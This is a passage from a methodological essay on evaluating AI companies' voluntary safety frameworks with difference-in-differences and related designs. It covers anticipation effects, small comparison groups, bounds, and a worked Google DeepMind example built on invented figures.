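The Transparency Index is the best of these for studying the frameworks that companies published in February 2025, because its first edition came out seven months before the Seoul commitments announced them. However, its average score moved from 37 to 58 to 40.7 over the three editions, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of method each time. In 2023 the researchers gathered what companies had already published. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. In 2025 they revised the indicators and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) shows that revisions were planned from the start.

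A new scoring method wouldn't bias a comparison between companies if it moved every score by the same amount, because subtracting one company's change from another's would cancel the effect. But between 2024 and 2025 Amazon's score fell by 2 points, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Some of this was a real loss of transparency, as Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information. Separating that loss from the effect of the new indicators would require rescoring the old documents under the new rules.

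The index also shows how a tiny comparison group can distort a result. Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only AI21 Labs has no framework, so it would be the whole comparison group. Its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The other five were among seven companies that averaged 36 in 2025, so they can't have gained nearly as much. A researcher using difference-in-differences would conclude that frameworks make companies much less transparent, when the only change in the comparison group was that one company began to disclose more.

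The AI Safety Index has a different baseline problem. Its first edition appeared in December 2024, between the Seoul announcement and the February 2025 deadline. A researcher who used it as the "before" reading would be measuring companies partway through their preparations.

SaferAI's ratings can't have a baseline, because a company without a framework has no text to rate. In the 2025 round, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median of 18% and a maximum of 34%. They plan to keep this method fixed, so later rounds could show whether revisions make frameworks better or worse. As they acknowledge, the ratings would reveal little about what companies do in practice, because a score depends on how detailed the document is, not on how careful the company is.

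The choice of measure can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%, because it also covers research and what companies publish about each model. An evaluation of Meta's framework could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which scorecard it used.

### Six months before, six months after

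Incident counts go back further than any of the scorecards, so they can be compared before and after an event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares reported incidents involving self-driving cars in the six months before and the six months after each of 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three steps in deployment, such as Waymo's launch of driverless cars in San Francisco.

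None of the 17 changes was statistically significant, and eight were in the opposite direction from what Abraham and colleagues expected. Incidents rose after four of the eight events they expected to reduce incidents, and fell after four of the nine they expected to increase them.

Using a six-month window assumes that the event had no effect before the window began. This is reasonable for a crash, which nobody expects. It is less reasonable for the other 14 events, because a company knows its own launch date in advance and regulators often consult the industry before they act.

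Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company has 10 incidents a month, cuts them to 6 while it prepares for a new rule, and reaches 4 once the rule applies. The full effect is a reduction of 6 a month. What the comparison finds depends on when preparation began:

| Preparation begins | Average in the six months before | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule takes effect | 10 | −6 |
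| Three months earlier | 8 | −4 |
| Six months earlier or more | 6 | −2 |

A six-month window before the Seoul deadline would fall entirely within the 265-day lead time, so it would contain no data from before the announcement.

Fixed windows also overlap when events come close together. In Abraham and colleagues' data, incidents rose after the US road safety regulator issued its second policy on automated driving in September 2017, and fell after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The months between the two events count as "after" for the policy and "before" for the crash. A cluster of incidents in those months would make the policy appear to increase incidents and the crash appear to reduce them. Abraham and colleagues explain the fall differently, noting that Uber suspended its tests within nine days of the crash. Both explanations may be partly right, and comparing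 two averages can't show how much each contributed.

There were also very few incidents to compare. The database contains 75 over 128 months, or three to four in a typical six-month window, so even a large effect could go unnoticed.

Abraham and colleagues used shorter, three-month windows for 22 events in deepfake governance. They found no significant change after one of these events, the EU AI Act's entry into force in August 2024. The European Commission had proposed the Act more than three years earlier, and many of its duties began after it entered into force, so neither window isolates the law's effect.

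California's records on self-driving cars are an example of better data. Companies that test there must report every collision within ten days, and must also report how far their cars drive. When Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the AI Incident Database rose because the press was paying attention. Over six years, the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12.

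### When a pledge changes what companies publish

A count can change even if safety doesn't, for example because of news coverage, or because of the pledge itself if it obliges companies to disclose more.

Seven of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators come from a commitment to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them. A company that had run all the relevant tests in private for years could raise its score by up to 23 percentage points just by publishing the results. A difference-in-differences analysis would treat this gain as an effect on safety practice, because only the companies that signed had promised to publish.

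The Transparency Index indicates how large such a gain can be. When its researchers asked companies to submit reports in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the 21-point rise in the average score. Several companies, for instance, stated for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. This is real progress in transparency, but it would be misleading to count it as a change in behaviour, since the companies had presumably trained their models that way all along.

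More disclosure makes a company look worse on incident counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count combines how often a system causes harm, how many people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

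The 2025 figure is based on only twelve database entries. Three of them each summarise many cases, and one of those three draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so OpenAI's record might have looked better if it had published nothing. The jump is probably due more to these summaries than to a change in how chatbots behave.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, faced the same difficulty when they checked 480 incidents for signs of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. They found at least partial compliance in 87.5% of the incidents that companies had detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of those that outsiders had detected. This gap is weaker evidence that internal monitoring works than it appears, because companies had detected only 24 of the incidents themselves, and those that catch a problem early may fix it before it reaches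 the database. The comparison is also partly circular, because Mumtaz and colleagues used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring.

New laws may not fill the gap. California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state, and New York will from 2027. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and neither requires the reports to be public.

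Researchers could avoid most of these problems by using an outcome that outsiders can measure themselves, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. The figures that Bengio and colleagues present begin with models from April 2024, one month before Seoul, but researchers could extend them backwards by attacking older models that are still available. This is easiest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. However, this outcome would only measure the finished model, not whether a company had followed its own procedures or secured its weights.

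### Looking for a comparison group

An evaluation needs a comparison group, however good its measure is. When companies adopt a policy at different times, researchers often compare early adopters with companies that haven't adopted it yet. AI developers tend to sign commitments in batches, which leaves little time for such a comparison.

For less than two months, the September signers of the White House commitments could stand in for companies without a pledge, and some of them were probably in talks during that time. After September, Apple was the only eventual signer that had not yet signed. It signed after launching its generative AI product, Apple Intelligence, so for much of the period it had far less to apply the commitments to.

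The early frameworks allow a longer period for comparison. Anthropic published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit, where most other developers first promised to write one. A researcher could compare Anthropic, and later OpenAI, with the rest during those months. However, Anthropic's most important promised safeguards did not start until May 2025, so this comparison can measure the effect of having a policy but not of those safeguards.

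By September 2024, four companies had frameworks and another 13 had promised one by the following February, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Those 13 would be the natural comparison group for the four, but after Seoul they were also preparing to adopt frameworks, and seven now have. Their early preparation could therefore hide part of the effect.

Developers also learn from each other. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep their commitments, and all sixteen White House signatories belonged to a government consortium on AI safety. Stelling and colleagues hope their ratings will encourage companies to copy each other's best practices. Such copying is good for safety but reduces the estimated effect.

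Some developers have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, and they differ widely. Alibaba and DeepSeek build highly capable models under Chinese law, and DeepSeek has signed a similar domestic pledge. Midjourney makes images. Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which tend to want more documentation. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Midjourney scored 14, while Writer and AI21 Labs were both in the top three. A researcher's choice of which of these developers to include could change the result considerably.

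The period between adoption and regulation is also short. European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, less than six months after the February wave of frameworks, and California's law followed in January 2026. Both apply mainly to the companies with frameworks. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on transparency. A study that ran into 2026 could easily attribute an effect of the law to a voluntary framework. Ending the study in July 2025 would reduce this problem but not solve it, because companies knew that the European rules were coming.

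### What a dozen companies can reveal

Suppose that a researcher solved all these problems and had twelve adopters, six comparison companies and a score out of 100 for each, before and after. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the change in score varies from one company to another. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those changes, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{6}} = \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

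The Transparency Index gives a rough idea of $s$. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell by between 2 and 37 points from 2024 to 2025. The standard deviation of these changes is about 14 points, so the standard error would be about 7. A study would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect were about 2.8 times the standard error, or 20 points. That is more than the full 16-point effect in the earlier invented example.

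Detecting anticipation would be even harder. If adopters improved by 10 points during the lead time, a pre-trend test would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time.

The calculation is crude. The Transparency Index changed its indicators, which probably made the scores vary more, so a steadier measure would help. On the other hand, the list leaves out companies whose scores rose, and including them would increase the spread. The formula also treats the companies as independent, but seven of them published their frameworks in the same month, so anything else that happened to adopters at that time would affect many of them at once.

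Testing more models per company wouldn't solve this. Ten models from OpenAI can give a precise picture of OpenAI, but they are not ten independent tests of whether frameworks work, because they all reflect the same management, framework and legal pressure.

With very small groups, a researcher may prefer a permutation test, which measures how unusual the result would be if the labels "adopter" and "non-adopter" had been assigned at random. But only one of the six companies that appear in every edition of the Transparency Index has no framework, so there are only six ways to assign the labels. The smallest possible p-value is therefore one in six, or 0.17, and no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect.

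### What outside assessors could find out

Researchers may soon have better dates, although they can't create more companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

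Access of this kind could in principle establish when a company implemented a promise. Software records would show when a filter first ran on real traffic, and security logs would show when the company restricted access to its weights. Minutes and planning documents might show when executives made the decision. Assessors could then check whether a company was already running a test in 2024 that it first published in 2025.

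Evaluators can also study the period before they arrived. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to compare the company's recent rate of progress with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Evaluators could similarly use old records to establish a baseline for safety practices, if the company kept them.

Publication may be harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in that assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. A safeguard's start date is less sensitive than a description of how the safeguard works, so a company might agree to release the date. At OpenAI, assessors would first need a scope that includes the history of past commitments as well as the safety of current models.

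Even a reliable date would not show why the company acted. Staff can say whether they built a test because of the framework, but they may remember events in a way that favours a policy they helped to write. Both companies have had frameworks since 2023, so a difference-in-differences study using the assessors' findings would also need equally detailed records from developers without a framework, but those developers have made no such promises for an assessor to check.

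## Which study designs can cope with anticipation, and what does each assume?

The simplest way to cope with anticipation is to measure change from a baseline before the announcement. This works if nobody had started preparing by that baseline, and if adopters and the comparison group would otherwise have changed by the same amount over the longer period. Researchers who doubt either condition can calculate bounds on the effect, which give a range rather than a single number. Google DeepMind has released just enough models to make several of these calculations possible for its framework, but too few to show whether the results are reliable.

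### Moving the baseline back

In the invented example, adopters scored 40 before the announcement, 52 during the lead time and 60 after implementation, while the comparison group scored 35, 37 and 39. The standard estimate was 6 points, but the full effect was 16. A researcher who moves the baseline to before the announcement still has to decide what to do with the lead time:

| Procedure | Role of the lead time | Estimate |
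|---|---|---|
| Standard method | Baseline | 6 |
| Date the commitment from its announcement | Part of "after" | 13 |
| Drop the lead time | None | 16 |
| Estimate two effects | A period of its own | 10 in the lead time, 16 after implementation |

Dating the commitment from its announcement requires the least inside knowledge, because the date is in the published document. Piccininni and colleagues cite researchers who recommend this approach as a way to "immunize" a study against anticipation. The estimate of 13 is the effect of deciding on the framework, averaged over one period of preparation and one of practice. Companies that later abandon the practice still count as adopters.

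Moving the baseline back requires the two groups to share a trend for two periods instead of one. If half of the 10-point pre-trend was a difference in trends that continued, the full effect was only 6 points. The earlier baseline removes the error from anticipation, but the difference in trends still adds 5 points in each of the two periods, so the estimate for the period after implementation is 10 points too high.

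Dating from the announcement also fails if companies started preparing after an internal decision that came earlier. A researcher can handle this by allowing for a known number of affected periods, as in the method that Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) developed for groups that adopt a policy at different times. Take a company that implements its framework in period $g$, and let $k$ be the number of earlier periods in which it may already have reacted. Piccininni and colleagues set out the assumption, which in simplified notation is

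$$E[\,Y_t(g) \mid G=g\,] = E[\,Y_t(\text{never}) \mid G=g\,] \quad \text{for every period } t < g-k.$$

Here $G$ is the period in which a company implements, and $Y_t(\text{never})$ is what its outcome would be in period $t$ if it never implemented. In words, the plan had no average effect on adopters more than $k$ periods before implementation. The baseline is the last period before the anticipation window, which is the $k$ periods leading up to implementation. In the example, $k = 0$ gives the standard estimate of 6 and $k = 1$ gives 16. *Anticipation*, a software guide on Sant'Anna's website, explains that a baseline inside the window "contaminates every comparison drawn from it".

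Choosing $k$ is difficult. Fenaroli shows that making the window one period longer adds that period's pre-trend to the estimate, which here means 6 + 10. The researcher therefore assumes that the whole pre-trend is anticipation, not a difference in trends. A single $k$ also has to cover every adopter, although AI developers have promised lead times from zero to about ten months. A company that adopts later is no longer a clean comparison once it enters its own anticipation window.

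Dropping the lead time uses the same baseline. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) calls this "backing up" the analysis, keeping only earlier periods that are far enough from the start of treatment. According to Gong, researchers who suspect anticipation usually drop the data closest to treatment, arguing that people react only within a fixed time beforehand. If people react earlier than assumed, some anticipation remains in the baseline. A study of the Seoul commitments that dropped only the last three months before the deadline would keep almost six months in which companies already knew about the deadline.

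Dropping data can also hide harm, such as the 8 points adopters lost during the lead time in the version of the example where they postponed safety work.

Estimating two effects keeps that information. The researcher fits an equation such as

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta_1(\text{adopter}_i \times \text{lead time}_t) + \beta_2(\text{adopter}_i \times \text{after}_t) + \varepsilon_{it},$$

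where $\alpha_i$ is company $i$'s usual level, $\lambda_t$ covers whatever affects every company in period $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. In the example, $\beta_1$ is 10 and $\beta_2$ is 16, both measured from before the announcement. Fenaroli cites a 2011 study of in-work benefits by Blundell, Francesconi and van der Klaauw that has this distinction in its subtitle, "Announcement and Implementation Effects".

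This is the most informative of the simple methods, but it makes the same assumption about trends as the others. It also estimates only one average effect for the whole lead time, so the effects of early testing and a rushed release could cancel out. Splitting the lead time into shorter periods would reveal both, if there were enough data for each period.

### Synthetic control

Researchers who have only one adopter, or who doubt that any comparison company resembles it, can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of comparison companies. They choose the weights to match the adopter's past scores as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the later gap between the adopter and this average. Piccininni and colleagues, citing Abadie's 2021 guide to the method, say that the assumption of no anticipation is crucial here too. The remedy for anticipation is to choose the weights using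 only data from before the announcement.

To see why, suppose an adopter scores 40 before the lead time, 52 during it and 60 after implementation. Over the same periods, one comparison company scores 40, 42 and 44, and another, which improves sharply for unrelated reasons, scores 40, 62 and 64. If the researcher includes the lead time when choosing weights, each comparison company gets half, because that reproduces the adopter's 40 and 52. The synthetic control then scores 54 after implementation, so the estimated effect is only 6. The researcher has treated the adopter's early compliance as part of its normal path.

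Now suppose several years of earlier data show that the adopter closely followed the slower company. If the weights are based on those years alone, that company gets all the weight, and the estimate is 16.

Synthetic control replaces parallel trends with the assumption that a weighted combination of non-adopters that matched the adopter in the past would have continued to match it. A long history makes this more believable. With only one earlier score of 40, any weights fit perfectly, and the estimate could be anything from −4 to 16. Gong adds that even weights that fit well before treatment may give a poor comparison afterwards if they were fitted to a period that includes anticipation, because only future adopters react. Gong leaves open whether synthetic control or difference-in-differences copes better.

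A permutation test would also be weak here, because with one adopter and six comparison companies the smallest possible p-value is one in seven, or about 0.14.

### A test and a correction

Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, treat anticipation as a labelling error. The data label a company as untreated until its official start date, but the company may already be behaving as if it had started. In their simplest case, the effect is the same for everyone and a share $p$ of adopters starts one period early. The standard estimate is then

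$$\text{DiD} = \text{ATT} \times (1-p).$$

In the example, 6 = 16 × (1 − p), so five eighths of the adopters would have started early.

Their correction adds the previous period's pre-trend back to the estimate, which again gives 6 + 10 = 16. Unlike the simpler methods, it also corrects the comparison group. Suppose half of the comparison companies will adopt a framework in the next period and have already gained 10 points by preparing for it. This raises the comparison group's average by 5 points and lowers the estimate by 5. Augustin and colleagues compare those companies with those not about to adopt, find the 10-point difference, and add half of it back to the estimate.

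This works only if some companies are free of anticipation throughout. A company that adopts just after the data end looks like one that never adopts, even if it was already preparing. Augustin and colleagues suggest collecting one more period of data, leaving out the last period, or excluding that company. Collecting more data would help only a little with the six companies that promised a framework at Seoul and have not published one, because nobody knows whether or when they will.

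They also estimate the effect at the moment companies actually start the practice. This requires estimating what share started early, which they do by comparing new adopters with companies that adopted before them. That comparison assumes parallel trends among companies with the practice as well as among those without it. They need the extra assumption because they don't observe when each company started.

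Augustin and colleagues recommend a two-step test before making any correction. They first check whether the groups' trends were parallel in periods too early to be affected by anticipation. If not, they advise against using difference-in-differences for a single estimate. If the trends were parallel, they check the period just before implementation and interpret any new difference as anticipation.

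This test is more informative than an ordinary pre-trend test, but it can't rule out a difference in trends that begins during the lead time for another reason, for instance because a developer's models suddenly became much more capable. It needs at least three periods before implementation, two of them clean, so a researcher could not run it on the invented scores.

Augustin and colleagues applied their methods to a voluntary computer-based exam system in Indonesia, meant to stop schools from cheating. They estimate that some of the schools concerned changed their behaviour early, about 15% in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019. They found anticipation in their test, but also signs that trends had already diverged for at least one group of schools.

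The method suits schools better than AI developers for two reasons. It assumes that a unit that anticipates gets the full effect early, which is plausible for a school that stops cheating but not for a company with a half-built test for biological risks. The method's statistical theory also relies on having many groups.

### Bounds from the share of companies that act early

Gong gives up on a single number and asks how large the bias could be. That depends on how many adopters anticipate and how strongly, so Gong limits both: at most a share $\pi$ of adopters anticipate, and their anticipation effect is no larger than the true effect. For a beneficial policy, the true effect then lies within these limits:

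$$\text{early compliance: } \text{DiD} \le \text{ATT} \le \frac{\text{DiD}}{1-\pi} \qquad\qquad \text{delay: } \frac{\text{DiD}}{1+\pi} \le \text{ATT} \le \text{DiD}.$$

The true effect was 16 in both versions of the invented example, but the standard estimate was 6 with early compliance and 24 with delay.

| Largest share that could have anticipated | Range with early compliance | Range with delay |
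|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 to 8 | 19.2 to 24 |
| 50% | 6 to 12 | 16 to 24 |
| 75% | 6 to 24 | 13.7 to 24 |
| 100% | 6 or more | 12 to 24 |

Delay is easier to deal with than early compliance. However many adopters delay, the standard estimate has the right sign and is at most twice the true effect. Gong also calculates that if the estimate is more than 3.3 times its standard error, the effect remains statistically significant whatever share of adopters delayed. These guarantees don't extend to early compliance, because the upper limit grows without bound as the share of adopters who comply early approaches 100%.

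The bounds can miss the true effect if $\pi$ is set too low. A researcher who assumed that at most half of the adopters complied early would get a range of 6 to 12, which excludes the true effect. The worst case is full early compliance, which makes the standard estimate zero. Dividing by $1-\pi$ doesn't change that, so for any assumed share below 100%, both bounds would be zero even though the framework had raised scores by 16 points.

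Gong suggests basing $\pi$ on how many people had access to advance information. Another option is the share of all units that end up treated, on the idea that a policy with wider reach produces more advance signals. With twelve adopters and six comparison companies, that share would be two thirds, giving a range of 6 to 18. But AI developers write their own frameworks, so every adopter has advance information, and any maximum much below 100% is hard to justify.

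Gong's own application fits these assumptions better. In the 1990s, Illinois offered experienced teachers an incentive to retire early. An earlier study had found that this did not harm pupils' test scores and even found some gains. Teachers who expected the offer may have made less effort beforehand, lowering the baseline scores. Gong finds that this could have inflated the estimated effect by up to about 30%. For eighth-grade reading, the gain remained statistically significant unless about 70% or more of eligible teachers had anticipated the offer.

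Gong also allows the comparison group to expect a policy that never reaches it. Suppose up to half of the companies in each group anticipate something, and a fifth of those guess wrong about whether they will adopt. The range in the early-compliance example becomes about 5.5 to 10, so the true effect could be below the standard estimate of 6. All of these bounds still assume parallel trends.

### Bounds when trends may differ too

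Fenaroli relaxes both assumptions together, using the pre-trend to limit how wrong they can jointly be. If $a$ of the example's 10 points are anticipation, the remaining $10-a$ points are a difference in trends. Fenaroli then assumes that the difference in trends after implementation, in either direction, is at most $M$ times as large as the earlier one. The effect on adopters therefore lies between

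$$6 + a - M\,|10-a| \quad\text{and}\quad 6 + a + M\,|10-a|.$$

Setting $M = 1$ means that later differences in trends are no larger than earlier ones.

| Anticipation effect | Earlier difference in trends | Range for the effect if $M = 1$ | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −4 to 16 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 to 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 to 16 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 to 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | None |

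If a researcher knows only that anticipation was between 0 and 10 points, every possibility in the table remains open and the effect could be anywhere from −4 to 16 points. Showing that anticipation was between 5 and 10 points narrows the range to between 6 and 16, so the researcher can conclude that the framework helped.

Assuming a minimum amount of anticipation narrows the range of possible effects because anticipation and a difference in trends are explanations for the same 10 points. If at least 5 points were anticipation, at most 5 were a difference in trends, which also limits how far the trends could have diverged later. Merely allowing for anticipation can't narrow the range, because if zero anticipation is still possible, so is every effect that was possible without it.

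Justifying the narrower range therefore requires evidence that companies acted early, such as dated records of tests they built to comply with a framework. It also requires evidence that they did not delay safety work in anticipation. If adopters might have delayed safety work by up to 5 points, the range widens to between −14 and 16.

The *breakdown value* in the last column is the value of $M$ at which the data first stop supporting the conclusion that the framework helped. It measures how large later differences in trends would have to be, compared with earlier ones, for the conclusion to fail. With no anticipation, a later difference 0.6 times the size of the earlier one is enough. With 5 points of anticipation, the later difference would have to be 2.2 times the size of the earlier one.

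Following companies for longer makes the range wider, because differences in trends can build up. In the example, the standard estimate one period later is 10, and 5 to 10 points of anticipation give a range of 5 to 25, twice as wide as before.

### How advance notice weakened a Medicare result

Fenaroli applies these bounds to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drug coverage to the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. It became law in December 2003, and coverage began in January 2006. In between, people could put off buying drugs until they were covered, or spend more because they expected to save money later. Fenaroli compares the drug spending of people aged 65 to 70 with that of people aged 60 to 64, using data from 2000 to 2007.

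The announcement date makes it possible to estimate the amount of anticipation. The law was largely unexpected, so any difference in trends from 2001 to 2003 can't be anticipation. Fenaroli assumes that differences in trends in 2004 and 2005 were no larger than the largest of those earlier ones. Any difference beyond that limit must then be anticipation. Assuming that anticipation grew by the same amount in both years, she finds that it lowered the older group's spending by between 27% and 50% of the largest pre-trend each year. This fits Alpert's earlier finding that people used fewer drugs after the announcement.

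If we assume no anticipation, the conclusion that Part D raised drug spending in 2006 has a breakdown value of 1.97, meaning that it holds as long as the difference in trends after coverage began was less than 1.97 times the largest difference before it. When Fenaroli allows for the estimated anticipation, the breakdown value falls to between about 1 and 1.6, because people had been delaying purchases and part of the apparent increase in 2006 was a recovery from an artificially low 2005. At the lower end of that range, the conclusion still holds if later differences in trends were no larger than the largest earlier one, but with almost no margin.

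Not every policy has such a clear announcement. Fenaroli also studies a 2007 reform of school funding in New York City, which followed a lawsuit that began in 1999. Private schools that expected to lose pupils might have closed at any time in those years. Because she has no period that is clearly free of anticipation, she assumes that anticipation was at most a fraction of the reform's effect. She tests the conclusion that the reform reduced the number of private schools near each public school that gained funding by less than 0.1 on average. That conclusion's breakdown value is about 1.3 if she assumes no anticipation, but about 0.52 if she allows anticipation to be up to 30% as large as the effect. AI commitments that come out of long negotiations may also lack a period that is clearly free of anticipation.

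### A study of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024 but gave no exact implementation date. A researcher could substitute 4 February 2025, when the company published the second version.

The framework originally covered four risk areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A reasonable outcome is the share of these areas in which DeepMind had tested a model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it to the public. The researcher would need dated internal test records, because a change in published reports could reflect more disclosure rather than more testing. DeepMind may already have been testing its best models before the announcement. If it had covered all four areas by then, the share could not rise, and the researcher would need to measure how thorough the tests were.

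Counting each new generation of Gemini, the company's main series of models, at its first release gives:

| Period | New generations | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), Gemini 1.5 (February 2024) | 2 |
| Lead time | Gemini 2.0 (December 2024) | 1 |
| After implementation, to July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 (March 2025) | 1 |

The count stops in July 2025 because European legal duties began in August. Including smaller models and updates would raise the numbers, but related models often share tests. Some would also be hard to classify as before or after the stand-in date. For example, DeepMind released Gemini 2.0 Pro on 5 February 2025, one day after that date, so it presumably did most of its testing during the lead time.

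Even if a researcher found suitable comparison companies with similar records, four models would permit only some of the remedies:

| Remedy | Do the counts permit it? |
|---|---|
| Date from the announcement | Yes, with two models on each side |
| Allow for one affected period | Yes, with Gemini 1.5 as the baseline |
| Drop the lead time | Yes, with two models before and one after |
| Estimate two effects | Yes, but each effect depends on one model |
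| Synthetic control | No, since two earlier models are too few to choose weights |
| Two-step test and correction | No, since the method needs many adopters |
| Bounds from the share that anticipates | Barely, since one company's share is either 0% or 100% |
| Bounds that also allow for different trends | Yes, with one trend from before the announcement |

The last of these is the most promising, because it makes use of the announcement date in the same way as the Medicare analysis. Suppose the records showed the following, with invented figures and five comparison companies:

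| Share of risk areas tested | First model before | Second model before | Lead time | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Comparison companies | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Gap in points | 15 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The standard estimate is 50 − 30 = 20 points. Before the announcement, the gap changed by 5 points, which can only be a difference in trends. If later differences in trends were no larger, anticipation added between 15 and 25 points during the lead time, when the observed increase was 20 points. (Anticipation can exceed the observed increase if the underlying trend went the other way.) The effect of the framework is then between 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 and 20 + 25 + 5 = 50 points, so even the lower end is well above the standard estimate.

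This result is fragile, because one extra test on one model would turn it from a clear benefit into a result compatible with serious harm. Suppose the adopter had tested its second model in one more risk area, raising that model's score from 25% to 50%. The gap would have changed by 20 points before the announcement and by −5 during the lead time. The standard estimate would still be 20, but the range would now run from −25 to 55. The bounds also don't allow for chance variation, which nobody can estimate reliably from one company.

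### What to record before a commitment becomes public

A study planned in advance could collect evidence that is hard to reconstruct later, though it could not increase the number of companies available to study. The most valuable evidence is probably a record of a company's existing plans. Before executives decide on a commitment, an outside assessor could take a confidential, dated copy of the release schedule and the list of safety tests that staff already intend to run. If the company later moved a release forward, the researcher could detect the change by checking the schedule. If the company ran a test that was already on the list, the researcher would have less reason to attribute the test to the commitment.

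The assessor could also record the date of the decision and agree with the company on what counts as implementing each clause, such as the first day a filter runs on all users' requests. This would stop either side from choosing a convenient date afterwards.

Researchers would need to measure the outcome several times before the announcement, the same way each time, at both adopters and comparison companies. Keeping access to old models would let them retest those models if the method had to change. They should also ask the comparison companies whether they expect to make a similar commitment.

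Before seeing any results, researchers should write down how much anticipation and how large a difference in trends they consider plausible. In the invented example, raising the minimum anticipation effect from 0 to 5 points changed the conclusion from "possibly harmful" to "helpful", so researchers who set this value after seeing the results could be tempted to pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

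Microsoft published the draft of its code of conduct in September 2026, so researchers would have to reconstruct the period before that from older models and records. But the revised code is not due to guide development until 2027, so they could still start collecting data during the lead time.
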